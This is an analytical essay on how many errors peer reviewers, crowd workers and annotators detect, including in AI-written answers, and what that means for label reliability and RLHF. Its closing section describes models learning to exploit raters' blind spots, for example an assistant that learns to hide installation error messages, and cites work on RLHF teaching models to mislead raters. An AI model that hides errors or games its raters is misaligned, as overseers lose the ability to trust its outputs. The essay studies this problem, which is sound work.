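Planted errors might be unusually hard to find, so it helps to look at errors that were already in papers. BioMed Central's medical journals publish every submitted version of a paper alongside the reviewers' comments. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports with CONSORT, a standard checklist of what such a report should contain.

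After review, 38% of the reports still did not specify how the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments was generated. Half did not specify whether the study was blinded, and 55% did not adequately report the results for the main outcomes.

These are errors of omission, and peer review fixed few of them. Of the 46 original manuscripts that omitted how the random sequence was generated, 11 (24%) included it by the final version. Missing information was also added to 11 of the 57 manuscripts that lacked information on blinding (19%), 9 of the 41 that lacked the sample size calculation (22%), and 9 of the 59 that omitted how the researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients (15%).

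These repair rates are only a rough guide to detection, because authors ignored some of the reviewers' requests and may have made some additions unprompted. A typical manuscript also had two reviewers, and if two people working independently catch 20% of omissions between them, each catches only about 11%. The sample excludes rejected manuscripts, in which reviewers may have spotted more.

Hopewell and colleagues needed only 15 to 20 minutes per report to check for the missing items using the checklist, so the omissions were not hard to see for someone who knew what to look for.

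In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 readers in seven countries a more direct task. They asked them to search the tables and figures of a published heart-failure study for discrepancies, meaning results or statements that could not both be true. The study contained 39. For example, it reported that 18.1% of a 200-patient group had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5% of the group. It also reported a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 as a change of −29.3 instead of −7.

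On average, the readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies. 62% of readers found none, and 82% missed even the one noticed most often. No one noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart-failure severity scale that runs from 1 to 4.

Several things about the test kept this rate down. Half the readers were medical students, and the median time spent was 20 minutes. Only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both main tables, and many had been considering the study's conclusions instead. Experience and time helped only a little, as readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found just 11.5%.

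The researchers were not neutral either, because they had already criticised the heart-failure paper in print and wanted journals to tell readers about discrepancies instead of leaving readers to find them. But their scoring was generous, and a stricter count would have given an even lower rate. Someone who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all the discrepancies of that type in it. The researchers also dropped a category of problems because, in hindsight, it seemed unfair to expect readers to report it.

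### The detection rates compared

| Experiment | Readers | Errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented migraine trial, 1998 | 203 reviewers | 10 major | 32% |
| | | 13 minor | 25% |
| BMJ trial of hidden names and signed reports, 1998 | 221 reviewers | 8 weaknesses | about 25% |
| BMJ training trial, all reviewers, three papers | 418 to 522 reviewers per paper | 9 major per paper | 29%, 30% and 33% |
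| | | 5 minor per paper | 17% to 22% |
| BMJ training trial, second paper only | untrained reviewers | 9 major | 24% |
| | trained reviewers | 9 major | 33% to 35% |
| Invented antibiotic trial, 2010 | 210 reviewers in two groups | 5 subtle, positive result | 8% |
| | | 5 subtle, no difference | 17% |
| Invented surgical safety study, 2016 | 119 reviewers | 5 subtle | under 20% |
| Published heart-failure study, 2015 | 260 readers, half of them students | 39 natural discrepancies | 4.7% |

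Reviewers caught roughly a quarter to a third of major flaws and less than a fifth of subtle ones. An average over the whole table would mean little because it would depend mostly on how many subtle errors the researchers planted. The BMJ training trial is the best single source for major flaws because it had the most reviewers and its results were similar across three different papers.

The most recent figures for human reviewers in the table are from 2016. The planted-error tests of 2025 and 2026 by Xi, Litvak, Zubeldia and their colleagues used AI models as reviewers. Some experiments with human reviewers since 2016 measured something other than error detection. Boudreau describes one from 2020 in which Cobey and colleagues sent an already published *Nature* article to biomedical journals. Of the 308 that responded, four accepted it and 94.5% rejected it. The experiment tested whether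 journals reject a duplicate, so it cannot show how many errors a reviewer would have found.

### Whether reviewers noticed more than they reported

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unwittingly took part in a BMJ experiment, probably the 1998 trial, that planted eight errors in a paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled that she told the editors the paper was beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered further comments, which they never requested. She thought many reviewers would likewise "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and go back to their own work. In her view, reviewing is a matter of interpretation and judgement, and the BMJ had treated it as a hunt for errors.

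Schroter and colleagues raised a good objection to their own trial. A reviewer who stops after three errors gets the same score as one who can find only three.

But early stopping cannot explain the errors missed by reviewers who did not reject the doctored papers. They had not found a fatal flaw that would justify stopping, yet they reported fewer errors than the reviewers who rejected them. In the training trial, most of them did not mention the biased randomisation, the easiest error to find.

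We can also estimate how much early stopping could matter. About two thirds of the reviewers recommended rejecting the first paper in the training trial. If each of them had noticed two more major errors than they listed, the average across all reviewers would rise from 2.58 to about 3.9 out of nine, a detection rate of 43%. Two is a guess, but a fairly generous one, and it still leaves more than half the major errors unnoticed.

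The antibiotic trial provides stronger evidence. About 97% of reviewers of its positive version recommended publication, so they had good reason to list mistakes that needed correcting before the paper came out, yet they reported only 8% of the errors. Some may have thought the errors too small to mention. Okike suggested to Retraction Watch that this had happened in the surgical safety study, where reviewers may have concentrated on larger issues instead of typos. This explanation is less convincing for the heart-failure study, because Cole and colleagues asked readers only for discrepancies, and most could not find one.

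The reported rates therefore probably understate how many errors reviewers notice, especially in papers so bad that the first few errors are enough to justify rejection. Even so, it is unlikely that careful reviewers noticed most of the errors. The same caution applies to raters who have to choose between two answers, because a rater who has found one serious error in an answer has little reason to look for another. Getting a complete list requires asking for one and paying for the time it takes.

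### Whether the reviewers were typical

People who join an experiment may be keener than those who refuse. In the training trial, reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. If the 52% of reviewers who never joined had found as few errors as the dropouts, the average for everyone on the first paper would have been about 2.3 instead of 2.58, or 26% of the major errors instead of 29%. This bias affects the results for later papers more, because many of the weaker reviewers had left by then.

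On the other hand, Boudreau suggests that poor matching of reviewers to papers may have lowered detection at the emergency medicine journal. Editors normally choose reviewers who know the subject, but the journal sent its migraine paper to most of its reviewers. Poor matching probably mattered less in the training trial, where the papers were deliberately general and the errors were in method.

These two distortions partly cancel out, and neither looks large enough to change the overall result for major flaws. The results from readers of the heart-failure study are harder to generalise because the researchers recruited whoever was willing at conferences and workplaces.

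### Rejecting a bad paper without finding most of its errors

Reviewers can miss most of the errors in a paper and still reach the right verdict. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers of the migraine trial recommended acceptance. Boudreau calculates that if three such reviewers voted, the chance that a majority would accept the paper would be under 1.5%. Boudreau concludes from the wider research that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking good ones.

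Filtering works here because the paper had so many errors. A reviewer with an independent one-in-three chance of catching each of ten major errors would miss all ten only 1.7% of the time ((2/3)¹⁰). If the paper had just one major error, the same reviewer would miss it 67% of the time. Most of the AI answers that raters see are closer to the second case, because they are short and may contain only one error, such as a wrong date. A rater who misses that error has no other error to mark the answer down for.

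The same experiments do not provide a false alarm rate, because every reviewer received a doctored paper. Boudreau suggests that the researchers behind the migraine trial could have varied the number of errors, or sent some reviewers a version with none, to see whether more errors led to more rejections. Without such a comparison, we cannot rule out that some reviewers who rejected the migraine trial reject most of what they read.

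## What non-expert raters catch in AI-written answers

Crowd workers who judge AI answers also seem to miss most factual errors. Two experiments that come close to measuring their detection rate suggest that a single worker catches roughly a quarter to a third of the factual errors in answers written in an ordinary tone. Journal reviewers catch a similar share of major flaws. Lay people do much better at judging news stories, at least when researchers average many people's ratings.

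### Ten kinds of error

The 2023 experiment by Hosking and colleagues is the more detailed of the two. They gave four AI models three kinds of task: summarising a news article, writing a product description from a list of specifications, and answering a how-to question, such as how to make sloe gin. They also included the human-written text that came with each task, for a total of 900 answers.

The first group of workers, who marked errors, looked for ten kinds of problem: harmful content, bad grammar, claims to do things a chatbot cannot do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, misstatements of the request (which the researchers called inconsistency) and self-contradiction. The second group, who gave overall scores, could judge by whatever they thought important.

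The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it far less. Four kinds had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest.

The regression cannot show whether the second group missed the factual errors or noticed and ignored them. It also relied on the first group's marks to identify errors, and those marks were least reliable for factual errors, where chance-corrected agreement between workers was 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Random mistakes in the marks weaken the measured link with the scores, so factual errors may have affected the scores somewhat more than the regression suggests.

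Inattention does not explain the weak results on facts. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer the same model had written for a different prompt, and workers rated it lower than the answer beside it over 97% of the time. But anyone can tell that an answer is off topic just by reading it, and they can't spot a wrong date that way.

Workers could have looked up the date, and the researchers told those marking errors to use Wikipedia or Google, but workers probably did little searching. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have finished a pair in under three minutes. That leaves less than a minute and a half to read each answer, consider every kind of error and search for anything doubtful.

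Workers also marked the misplaced answers more often for factual errors and self-contradictions, although putting an answer under the wrong prompt introduces neither. Once workers disliked an answer, they apparently suspected it of other faults too, so some of their marks for factual errors reflect a bad general impression.

Workers in the first group also gave overall scores after checking for errors, and their scores tracked the errors more closely than the second group's did. Part of this difference would arise whenever the same person marks the errors and gives the score, but it also suggests that people give errors more weight when they have just been looking for them.

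### Confident answers get fewer error marks

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models answer cautiously, assertively, or in simple or complex language. Workers judged 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of those answers for each kind of error. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing an error, leaving out refusals.

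| Tone of the answer | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: workers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

In answers written with no instruction about tone, workers marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. They marked more than half as many errors as the researchers in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Workers rated the cautious answers as the least accurate of the five groups and the assertive ones as the most accurate. The researchers found the cautious answers the most accurate, partly because those answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could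 be wrong.

Dividing the workers' figure by the researchers' figure would give a detection rate if the workers had raised no false alarms. They probably raised some, so the true rate is lower. But the researchers also combined several workers' marks by majority, counting a tie as half, so an error that only one worker in four noticed was not counted. If four workers each had an independent 30% chance of marking an error, this rule would count about 22% of the errors, close to the result for answers with no instruction. By the same reasoning, a single worker would detect about 55% of the errors in cautious answers and 18% in assertive ones.

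The researchers' own figures are uncertain because they come from at most about 60 answers for each tone. The true error rate with no instruction could be from 12% to 32%, and the difference between cautious and assertive answers could be due to chance. Even at a 12% error rate, workers would have marked only about a third as many errors as the answers contained.

Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, but training a model on these scores will reward the tone either way, and the next group of raters will find errors harder to notice. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of the same quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models' training differed in other ways too.

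### Errors planted in one of two answers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran a small planted-error test with non-experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote two answers, most about five sentences long, to each of 100 questions on subjects such as the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The researchers then planted one to three errors, such as wrong numbers, names or dates, in one answer of each pair, trying not to change its style. They corrected any obvious errors in the other answer.

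Three annotators chose the answer they thought was better in each pair or called a tie. On average, they called 18% of pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 76.83% of the rest. Out of 100 pairs, that is about 63 right choices, 19 wrong ones and 18 ties.

This overstates how much they noticed, because someone who notices nothing will still guess right half the time. Suppose that annotators always chose correctly when they noticed an error, and otherwise guessed or called a tie. The 19 wrong choices were then unlucky guesses, and about 19 of the right ones were lucky. That leaves 44 pairs in which the annotator noticed something. If the doctored answers contained two errors on average, the detection rate for each error was only about 25%, since

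1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 0.44.

The rate would be 44% if every doctored answer contained one error, and 18% if each contained three. The estimate would be too low if annotators sometimes noticed an error and preferred the answer anyway. But seeing two answers side by side probably helped them notice errors.

### Crowd workers compared with GPT-4

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to count factual errors and checked its counts against those of crowd workers, who were paid $15 to $18 an hour. The workers counted errors in answers by Falcon 40B, an open model of the time, to 100 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers chose Falcon 40B because, by GPT-4's count, about half its answers contained an error.

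The researchers reduced both counts to a yes-or-no judgment of whether the answer contained any factual error. GPT-4 and the workers agreed on 61% of answers. Since GPT-4 flagged errors in about half the answers, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.22.

The researchers then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. If that rate held for all 39 disagreements, GPT-4 was right about 30 times and the workers nine times. Even if both were right on the 61 answers they agreed on, the workers judged at most 70 of the 100 answers correctly, compared with about 50 for someone who called every answer faulty.

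The workers' true score could be well below 70, because nobody rechecked the answers on which they and GPT-4 agreed, and both could have missed the same errors. The comparison also counts missed errors and false alarms together, so a detection rate can't be calculated from it. The people who settled the disagreements had already relied on GPT-4 for their main results, so they had reason to hope it was right.

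### When lay crowds do well

The best evidence in favour of non-experts comes from research on misinformation. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans rated the accuracy of news stories that Facebook's systems had picked out for fact-checking. Each read the headline and opening of 20 stories, spending about 36 seconds on each story. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 stories.

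The researchers averaged the lay ratings in politically balanced groups. When people could see who had published a story, the average of eight ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58. This was not significantly different from the correlation of 0.62 among the fact-checkers' own ratings. With 22 people, the correlation with the fact-checkers' average rose to 0.66. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per story, far less than a professional's time.

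This is an impressive result, but the benchmark is a little generous to the crowd. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, and the fact-checkers with each other one at a time. An average is steadier than a single rating, which makes it easier to match. If fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, a fourth one should correlate with the average of the other three at about

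0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72.

By this standard, 22 lay people come close to one fact-checker without quite matching them.

In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021) describe a less favourable test of their own. They had about 90 Americans judge the full text of each popular story from low-quality sites within three days of publication. A single professional agreed with the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Crowds of ordinary people agreed with the professionals less than 63% of the time, and crowds with high political knowledge did so 64% of the time. Machine learning raised the best result to 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional on the same stories.

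Sanderson and Tucker point out that many of Allen and colleagues' stories were months or years old, so the facts were well established. Some also came from mainstream outlets, whose stories lay people seem to judge better. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) later reviewed the wider research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and concluded in favour of crowds, though some of them had also worked on the favourable 2021 study.

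Rating a headline is easier than finding an error in an AI answer. A headline usually makes one short claim about a public event, so many readers know something relevant and anyone can search for it. A false story may also sound implausible or come from a publisher with a bad reputation. Neither clue helps a rater find one wrong year among twenty correct facts in an AI answer.

Averaging matters even more. Allen and colleagues stress that individuals often misjudged stories even when the crowd did well. Averaging cancels out mistakes that go in different directions, but not a mistake that almost everyone makes. Suppose ten people rate the accuracy of the answer that puts the first heart transplant in 1968. Nine miss the error and give it 5 out of 5, while the one who knows the right year gives it 1. The average is 4.6, which looks like the score of an accurate answer. An assertive tone makes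 this worse because it pushes most raters in the same direction.

To get the benefits of a crowd, a developer would have to pay many raters for each comparison. The NVIDIA preference set had three to five raters per comparison, whereas Allen and colleagues got their strongest result with 22.

### Medicine, law and science

The clearest recent test of lay readers comes from medicine, though its AI answers are from an old model. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues released the study in 2024 as *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, and NEJM AI published it in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

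In the main test, 96 lay people each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. So they rejected low-accuracy AI answers less often than doctors' answers (13% versus 19%).

That 13% is only a rough detection rate. An answer could count as low accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" accurate, so some of these answers may have contained nothing plainly false. The researchers also asked readers to imagine themselves as the patient and did not ask them to look for errors. Style probably helped the AI, since readers found even its low-accuracy answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, several of which were terse and full of typing errors.

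Recent studies in law explain why a lay rater would struggle, but they did not test lay raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models invented few facts, but they cited nonexistent statutes and applied real provisions where they were irrelevant. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. A lay reader has no obvious reason to doubt a confident judgment that cites statutes.

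Raters who reward answers for addressing the question directly also do little to favor accurate ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between how relevant an answer was to the question and whether it was correct.

According to *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), even experts rarely caught false citation details in AI answers about research papers until they had a list of errors to look for. One expert noticed a mistake because it was in their own name. Non-experts are unlikely to do better without such a list.

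Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several models in three rounds, using tasks from different disciplines. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, much as Hosking and colleagues' workers had. When the tasks became denser, they relied more on how well written an answer was and missed more errors.

### Whether errors have become rarer or subtler

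Errors have probably become rarer and subtler. The models that Hosking, Mitchell, Shekar and their colleagues tested are weak by today's standards, and current models almost certainly make fewer simple mistakes on everyday questions. But these studies used different questions and defined errors differently, so comparing their error rates would not reveal the size of the improvement.

More direct evidence of subtler errors exists, but it is mostly qualitative. Oliveira and colleagues found that plain factual mistakes and unstable reasoning were replaced by fluent answers whose plausible citations hid distortions of meaning. However, they deliberately changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so better models may not explain the change.

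Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that when AI systems answer health questions from retrieved documents, the answers can be literally accurate and still mislead patients. Patients may come away with a different impression than they would have got from the documents. A rater who checks such an answer one sentence at a time could find every sentence supported and miss the problem.

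Users tend to recognise errors by the poor quality of the content. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model makes up, and another 14% were unsure. More than half of the 68% said they recognised hallucinations mainly by poor content quality. People who rely on this sign will notice fewer errors as the writing improves.

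Training on human labels could add to this effect, because it discourages the errors raters notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose a model's answers contain 20 errors, ten obvious ones raters catch 60% of the time and ten hidden ones they catch 10% of the time. On average, raters catch seven of the 20, or 35%. If training then removes eight of the obvious errors but only two of the hidden ones, ten errors remain, and raters catch two of them, or 20%. Users are better off, because raters now miss eight errors instead of 13. But the detection rate has fallen by almost half with no change in the raters' skill, so a rate measured on an old model's answers may be much too high for a new model's.

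## How to turn a detection rate into an estimate of label reliability

People who use labels want to know how likely an approved answer is to be wrong. Estimating this requires the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the prevalence of wrong answers. The result also changes when several raters judge the same answer or when a rater compares two answers.

The calculations below use a detection rate of 29%, a false alarm rate of 5% and a prevalence of 10%. The detection rate is the share of major errors that reviewers found in the first paper of the BMJ training trial by Schroter and colleagues. All three values are illustrative, since nobody has shown that AI raters detect errors at the same rate as BMJ reviewers, and the other two are round numbers. The calculations also assume that each faulty answer contains only one error, so a rater who misses it approves the answer.

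### One rater

Out of 1,000 answers, 100 have an error and 900 are correct.

| | Answer has an error | Answer is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 29 | 45 | 74 |
| Rater approves it | 71 | 855 | 926 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 926 approved answers, 71 (7.7%) are wrong. The error rate before rating was 10%, so a rater's approval reduces the chance that an answer is wrong by less than a quarter. Of the 74 flagged answers, 29 (39%) are wrong. Most flagged answers are correct because correct answers are so much more common that the 5% flagged by mistake outnumber the 29% of wrong answers that raters catch.

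With d for the detection rate, f for the false alarm rate and p for prevalence, the general formulas are:

share of approved answers that are wrong = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

share of flagged answers that are wrong = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The second result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, f. If f is 2% instead of 5%, 62% of flagged answers are wrong, while the share of approved answers that are wrong barely changes.

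*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) provides real numbers to compare with these. In the study, 20 people (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) marked errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, one short section at a time. GPT-5 then searched the same sections for errors. Where the people disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers separately decided whether there was an error. By the experts' decisions, a first annotator caught 21% of the faulty sections, and 87% of the flags were right. By the fact-checkers' decisions, the figures were 20% and 75%.

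The experts judged that about 40% of the sections contained an error, and the fact-checkers judged that about 35% did. Together with the figures above, these shares imply a false alarm rate of roughly 2% to 4%. At those rates, about a third of the sections that an annotator approved contained an error. The annotators had a lower false alarm rate than the rater in the example, but a far larger share of what they read contained errors.

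The 21% detection rate may understate how well the annotators did their job. The experts read comments describing the suspected error before giving a final verdict, and a convincing comment could have swayed them. Some of the errors were false citations, which the annotators weren't required to check. On the other hand, the experts reviewed only 35 sections in which neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had noticed an error, all from answers where the researchers had told a chatbot to insert one. Any errors that both missed in other sections weren't counted, and including them would lower the rate.

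Scores for whole answers were even less informative. The annotators also rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 3, and the correlation between the average rating and the share of faulty sections was only −0.39. Most answers that had three or more sections and a perfect average rating contained at least one faulty section.

### Where to get the prevalence

Prevalence depends first on what counts as one item. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split 170 answers from eleven AI models into separate claims, an average of 11.3 per answer, and had three professional annotators check each claim against selected websites. Of the claims the annotators could settle, 21% were false. At that prevalence, 17% of the claims approved by the rater in the example would be false, as would 61% of the flagged claims.

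These questions were unusually hard because they all came from misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media. The annotators also failed to settle 29% of the claims, and nobody knows how many of those were false.

A small error rate per claim can become a large one per answer. If 1% of claims are false and the errors fall at random, an answer with eleven claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error. If 21% of claims are false, and an answer has seven claims that someone can confirm or refute, the chance is about 80%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which lowers both figures. Even so, more than 10% of answers on difficult topics probably contain a false claim.

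The detection rate has to use the same unit as the prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that when an AI judge with a detection rate of about 20% flags one item in ten, the true prevalence is between 29% and 56%. But that detection rate counted kinds of defect, while the flags counted single turns in a conversation. The paper treats the result as a rough illustration.

That estimate comes from a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests, and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on to correct the scores that AI judges give. It works back from the share of items flagged:

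p = (share flagged − f) / (d − f) = (0.074 − 0.05) / (0.29 − 0.05) = 0.10.

The formula can be used without having an expert check the batch, but it is very fragile when raters miss most errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and here it is only 0.24. If 7.4% of answers are flagged, the formula gives a prevalence of 17% when the false alarm rate is 3%, but under 2% when it is 7%. Few developers know their raters' false alarm rate that precisely, so it is safer, though expensive, to have experts check a random sample of answers. Niwa and colleagues put the cost at about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an answer of average length.

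### Majority votes and any-flag rules

Suppose three raters judge each answer. They all have the same detection and false alarm rates, and they make mistakes independently. The developer can reject an answer when at least two raters flag it, or when at least one does.

A majority vote catches an error if exactly two raters notice it or all three do:

3 × 0.29² × 0.71 + 0.29³ = 0.20.

An any-flag rule misses an error only if all three raters miss it:

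1 − 0.71³ = 0.64.

The same formulas, with 0.05 in place of 0.29, give the false alarms.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Approved answers that are wrong | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 29% | 5% | 7.7% | 39% |
| Majority of three | 20% | 0.7% | 8.2% | 76% |
| Any one of three | 64% | 14% | 4.4% | 33% |

A majority vote among three raters therefore catches fewer errors than a single rater does, because most raters miss the error and outvote those who catch it. With five raters, a majority catches only 15% of errors. Voting helps only when each rater catches more than half of the errors. At a detection rate of 60%, for example, a majority of three catches 65%.

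A majority vote is good at removing false alarms, so it suits a developer who wants a small set of confirmed errors and does not mind that the approved answers remain as unreliable as before.

The any-flag rule more than doubles the number of errors caught, but it flags 193 of the 1,000 answers, and two thirds of the flagged answers are correct. It works well as a first filter if someone more reliable then checks every flag, but as a final label it would penalize more correct answers than wrong ones.

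In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, three crowd workers judged whether each of 400 texts was consistent with its source. Of the texts that all three called consistent, 37.9% were not, so even unanimous approval can be weak evidence that a text is consistent. The workers may have shared a blind spot, but independent mistakes could also produce a figure close to 37.9%. More than three fifths of the texts were inconsistent by their original labels, and three independent workers who each caught 40% of the inconsistent texts would all miss about a fifth of them.

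### Errors that nearly everyone misses

The calculations so far treat all errors as equally hard to detect, which is unrealistic. BMJ reviewers reported biased randomisation far more often than errors about a study's context.

Suppose instead that each rater catches half of the errors 55% of the time and the other half 3% of the time. The average detection rate is still 29%, so the average alone can't distinguish this case from the previous one. But three raters under an any-flag rule now catch 91% of the easy errors and 9% of the hard ones, or 50% overall instead of 64%.

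Adding raters soon stops helping. With the mixture of easy and hard errors, ten raters catch 63% of the errors, compared with the 97% they would catch if all errors were equally hard. They also flag 40% of the correct answers. Nearly all the errors they miss are hard ones, because all ten raters lack the same knowledge.

A fourth rater would help more if they caught easy and hard errors equally often. Such a rater, also catching 29% of errors on average, would raise the three raters' combined detection rate from 50% to 64%. A fourth rater like the original three would raise it to only 54%.

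A planted-error test can reveal the problem if it records which rater caught each error. A second rater catches 29% of the errors the first one caught when all errors are equally hard, but 52% with the mixture. Overlap well above the average detection rate suggests that extra raters will add less than the simple formula predicts.

There is some evidence of shared mistakes among people who check AI answers. For Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 18 trained annotators compared AI answers with source documents, one sentence at a time. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, two agreeing annotators would have been right at least

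0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92

of the time. That calculation assumes only two possible labels. The annotators had four to choose from, which makes it less likely that two people would pick the same wrong one by accident, and the figure rises to about 97% if wrong choices are evenly spread. So annotators who agreed were wrong 11% of the time, when chance would explain 3% to 8%.

In their first round, Chen and colleagues called in more annotators only when the first two disagreed. This saves money, but no one else looks at an error that both missed. In the worked example, both miss 50% of the errors if all are equally hard, and 57% with the mixture.

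In the second round, every item was given to three annotators, and the weakest annotators were removed using the Dawid–Skene model. This model estimates each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. In its usual form it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so when several miss the same error, it can treat their shared answer as correct. The only annotator who knows enough to catch the hard errors may then receive a high estimated error rate.

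Mistakes shared by an AI checker and the labels it is tested against can also inflate its measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge produce one set of labels, then used them to test a checker that ran on nearly the same prompt as the judge. The checker was 93% accurate against those labels but only 74% accurate against the verified ones.

### When a rater chooses between two answers

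Suppose that a rater compares two answers that are identical except that one contains an error. A rater who notices it always picks the correct answer, and a rater who does not notice tosses a coin. Leaving false alarms aside, the correct answer wins

0.29 + 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.645,

or 64.5% of the time. So more than a third of the labels favour the wrong answer, even though the raters have no bias towards it.

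The Bradley–Terry model turns such percentages into scores. It gives each answer a score s and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This is the same σ function that appears in the loss formula for reward models. Solving for the difference gives

s_A − s_B = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.645 / 0.355) ≈ 0.60.

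Being free of the error is therefore worth 0.60 points. Now suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, raters prefer the one with a certain style 65% of the time. The style could be the assertive tone that went with higher scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiments. By the same formula, it is worth ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62 points. If only the wrong answer has the style, the difference is 0.60 − 0.62 = −0.02, so the style offsets the error and the correct answer wins 49.5% of the time.

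This assumes that the two effects add up. If raters who notice the error instead ignore style, and only the other 71% follow it, the correct answer would win 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.35, or about 54% of the time. The raters who miss the error would then have to prefer the style about 70% of the time to cancel the error's effect. Real raters probably fall between these two cases. In either case, a fairly ordinary preference for style can hide most of the signal about accuracy.

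### How missed errors affect training

The effect on training depends on which errors raters miss. With the mixture of easy and hard errors, raters choose a correct answer over one with an easy error 77.5% of the time, which gives a score difference of 1.24. They choose it over one with a hard error only 51.5% of the time, a difference of 0.06. Training therefore discourages the easy errors about twenty times as strongly as the hard ones.

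Almost anything raters like will outweigh a penalty of 0.06 points. Suppose an AI model does not know the year of the first heart transplant, and raters prefer an answer with a date to one without 55% of the time, which is worth 0.20 points. If wrong dates are among the hard errors, the model still gains a net 0.14 points by giving a wrong date, so it learns to guess.

Collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct for errors that raters can't detect. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that when raters see only part of what an AI system did, standard RLHF rewards whatever looks best to them, even with unlimited comparisons. In its example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error message assumes that the installation probably worked, so the assistant learns to hide the messages. A visible error has much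 the same effect if the rater lacks the knowledge to recognise it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on people's ratings can make raters approve more wrong answers.

Reward models can exaggerate the preferences in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on superficial features and found that they disagreed with most people in 39.4% of evaluations. It traced the disagreement partly to biases in the training data.

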